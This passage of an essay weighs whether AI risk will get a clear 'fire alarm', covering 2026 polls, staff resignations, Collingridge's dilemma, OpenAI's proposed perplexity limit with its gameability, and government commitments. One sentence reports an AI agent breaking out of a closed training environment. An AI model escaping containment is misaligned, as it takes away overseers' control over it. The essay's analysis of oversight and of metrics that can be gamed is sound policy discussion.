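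Grace's examples, like lists of successful inventions, are selected by outcome. They are risks that people eventually acted on, so they cannot show how often gradual concern comes too late. She says in a footnote that she suspects it will come too late for AI, but her practical advice does not depend on that suspicion. Fire alarms exist because somebody decided in advance what would set them off and how people should respond. She suggests doing the same for AI by choosing measurable benchmarks before there is social pressure to explain them away, getting authorities to agree on the response, and publishing how far away each benchmark is.

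### Public concern in 2026

In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, published on 8 October 2026, 64 percent of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8 percent said too slowly. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

Some employees at the companies have also quit over it. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to. On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI,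 urged other safety-minded staff to leave the leading companies.

Resigning requires a much greater sacrifice than answering a poll, so these departures are better evidence of sincere worry. People who stayed may be worried too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at above 10 percent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

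All this fits Grace's account better than Yudkowsky's in one respect. Concern spread over several years, with no single event that made it acceptable, and people can now say in public, without much embarrassment, that they fear AI. But Yudkowsky firmly predicted only that no sign before AGI would settle the matter for everyone, and experts still disagree. He also sketched a scenario, which he said he had invented as an illustration, in which the signs became blatant only very shortly before AGI. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027, then 2026 looks much like that scenario. We cannot yet tell who was right about the timing.

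In the United States, worry about AI is now close to common knowledge. Anyone who follows the news can learn that most people share it, and can assume that others know this too. (A 2026 Ipsos survey of 32 countries found more excitement in Asia and Latin America.) But a fire alarm also works because everyone knows to leave the building, and people don't agree on what to do about AI. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may want a ban, independent audits or only slower change at work.

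Even people who agree on what to do may be unable to do it alone. OpenAI says it paused work on its strongest models in September after an AI agent broke out of a closed training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports the company's argument that cautious companies will fall behind without shared rules. This problem differs from pluralistic ignorance. The students in the smoke-filled room would have lost nothing by leaving together, and needed only to learn that the others were worried. A company's managers may already know that their rivals are worried and still expect them to carry on.

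### Collingridge's dilemma

Waiting also makes a technology harder to control. David Collingridge described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people could easily change its course, but they don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have formed around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

Printing followed this pattern. Venice could easily have limited printing to a single firm in 1469, but nobody there had a good reason to. Francis I had a reason when he tried to stop printing in France in 1535, but by then his government could no longer work without it.

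Collingridge's dilemma is partly about knowledge and partly about power, so more research into a technology's effects cannot solve it alone. Collingridge advised favouring decisions that people can reverse if they turn out to be wrong. Another way to ease the dilemma is to agree in advance on which signs should trigger a response. People settle the response while that is still fairly easy and nobody knows exactly who will lose by it, and they apply it only if the sign appears. This also helps with the problem in the smoke-filled room experiment, because nobody has to be the first to call the situation dangerous.

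AI companies already do this to some extent. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards. One such ability is helping people with only basic technical training make and use biological or nuclear weapons. But each company writes its own framework, so one company's framework does not stop its rivals from carrying on.

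A warning sign can also stop being useful before anyone needs it. MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, was a standard measure of progress from 2020. The newsletter Understanding AI reports scores of 43.9 percent for the best model that year, 86.4 percent for GPT-4 by 2023 and 90.2 percent for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5 percent of the questions contain errors, so no model can score much above 93 percent by answering correctly. A danger threshold of 95 percent would therefore never have been reached, while a threshold of 85 percent would have triggered a warning about GPT-4.

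### A limit on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a sign that is harder to exhaust. Developers first train a language model to predict text, a stage called pretraining. The model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and perplexity measures how well these predictions match real text:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and n is the number of tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and a perfect model would have a perplexity of 1. Lower is better, so a limit on AI would be a score that companies agree not to go below. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss.

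In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own scores and argued that most AI methods build on an ability that comes from learning to predict, so perplexity should track general ability, including abilities nobody has thought to test. In a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he expected further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7, but did not know what they would be. If the logarithms are natural, that is a perplexity of about 2. He proposed that companies stop at an agreed limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a specific milestone.

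OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, took up the idea on 30 November in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how far AI may exceed human ability and let companies loosen the limits as safety methods improved. Constantin points out that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen if a company broke it.

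Four days later, Anthropic's chief science officer replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's scores too and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he saw drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the next stage of training, so companies would have a reason to get more out of that stage instead. They could also spend the time finding better ways to train models.

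A measure that ignores reinforcement learning can miss large gains in capability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that OpenAI's published perplexity scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, except for the larger GPT-4.5. A limit on this score set slightly beyond GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have ruled out GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5.2, whose gains over GPT-4 came almost entirely from later stages of training.

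In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to estimate how much a limit on perplexity would slow AI down. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still became more capable over time, at about half the pace of the best downloadable models (52 percent, with a range of 35 to 75). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, especially if companies put all their effort into the other stages of training.

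Perplexity would be quite easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that gives zero probability to any token containing the letter Z. A single zero makes the whole product in the formula zero, so the model's perplexity would be infinite and it would appear to be the least capable model in the world. An auditor would easily catch this trick but might miss a subtler one.

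Companies also divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the correct next word a probability of one in eight. If the first treats the word as one token, its perplexity is 8. If the second splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of one half, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the word no better. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so comparing perplexity per token would put Anthropic's models much closer to any fixed limit. Measuring per character would remove this difference. But any common limit will restrict some companies sooner than others, and each has a reason to favour the measure that restricts it least.

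It is also hard to know where to set the limit. Yudkowsky, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Physicists in 1939 knew roughly how many neutrons per fission would make a chain reaction possible. Pachocki, by contrast, has a precise number and a reason to expect something important near it, but no theory of what that will be.

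Larsen and colleagues, who work at the AI Futures Project, still favour the limit. They think a neutral third party could compare the companies' scores on a shared set of texts, and that companies could improve the standard once it existed. They are more worried that researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them. If the limit were then lifted, or one company broke it, AI could advance very quickly. They would therefore restrict this research too, although that restriction would be much harder to check than the scores.

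Their conclusion seems right, as long as nobody relies on perplexity alone. The score is available early in a model's development, so it can flag models that need closer examination before anyone uses them. Companies would also need limits based on what finished models can do, because two models with the same perplexity can differ widely.

### What governments have promised

Governments have made several commitments on AI in 2026, but few include conditions under which anyone would have to stop. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Altman has suggested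 that discussing perplexity could help companies meet their promise under the accord to develop safety standards.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. It sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign it. Trump said after meeting President Xi in November that the two countries had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

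On 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year. That is fast for international diplomacy, but if the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will grow about tenfold in that time. The European Union has a binding law, but in July it postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

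These commitments are more than Yudkowsky's argument would lead us to expect, and they show that public concern has had some effect. The auditors and safety teams may also matter later, because an agreed limit can work only if outsiders can check a company's measurements. So far, though, governments have mostly agreed to watch AI more closely, without agreeing on what to do if they see something alarming.

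### The case against acting early

Some people decline to act for reasons other than pluralistic ignorance. Limits on AI are certain to do some harm, while the harm they are meant to prevent may never happen. OpenAI's leaders, who want limits, also say that AI is already speeding up scientific discovery and helping to find treatments for diseases. If a limit delays a treatment by a year, some patients who would otherwise have lived will die, whether or not the danger was real.

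A rough rule is that a measure is worth taking if

chance of the danger × share of the harm prevented × size of the harm > cost of the measure

Suppose the harm would be a hundred times as large as the cost of a measure against it. If the measure would prevent half the harm, it is worth taking when the danger is more than 2 percent likely. If it would prevent only a tenth, the danger must be more than 10 percent likely. Someone who puts the danger at 5 percent should support the effective measure and oppose the weak one. People who oppose a particular limit may therefore be just as worried about AI as its supporters, but less confident that the limit would work. This objection applies to a perplexity limit that companies could get around with more reinforcement learning.

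False alarms also make people less willing to listen to the next one. Grace collected posts from people who were ignoring fire alarms in an airport, a hospital and their own homes, at least one of them because the alarm went off so often. If forecasters predict that AI will transform research in 2027 and little happens, people will be less willing to listen to them in 2030, even if they are right that time. Confident predictions about one technology can fail repeatedly, as the exaggerated hopes for radium and cheap electricity did in the history of atomic energy.

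Early rules can also aim at the wrong thing. The archbishop of Mainz restricted German translations in 1485, but his order did not cover what Luther later wrote directly in German. A limit on pretraining could similarly leave companies free to make the same progress by other means, while politicians believe they have dealt with the problem.

Yudkowsky answered people who want to wait with an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. If we learned that aliens would land in thirty years, we would start thinking about it today. This is a good argument for research, independent testing and better monitoring, which cost little and would be useful even if the danger proved small. The example supports halting development much less strongly, because preparing for the aliens does not require anyone to give up a valuable technology in the meantime.

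Limits that depend on an agreed sign fall between these two. They restrict little until the sign appears, so they need not hold back AI much if the danger never develops. But the sign has to be a good one. If it appears too easily, AI development would halt for no reason. If companies can avoid it, the limits would never take effect, even if the danger were real.
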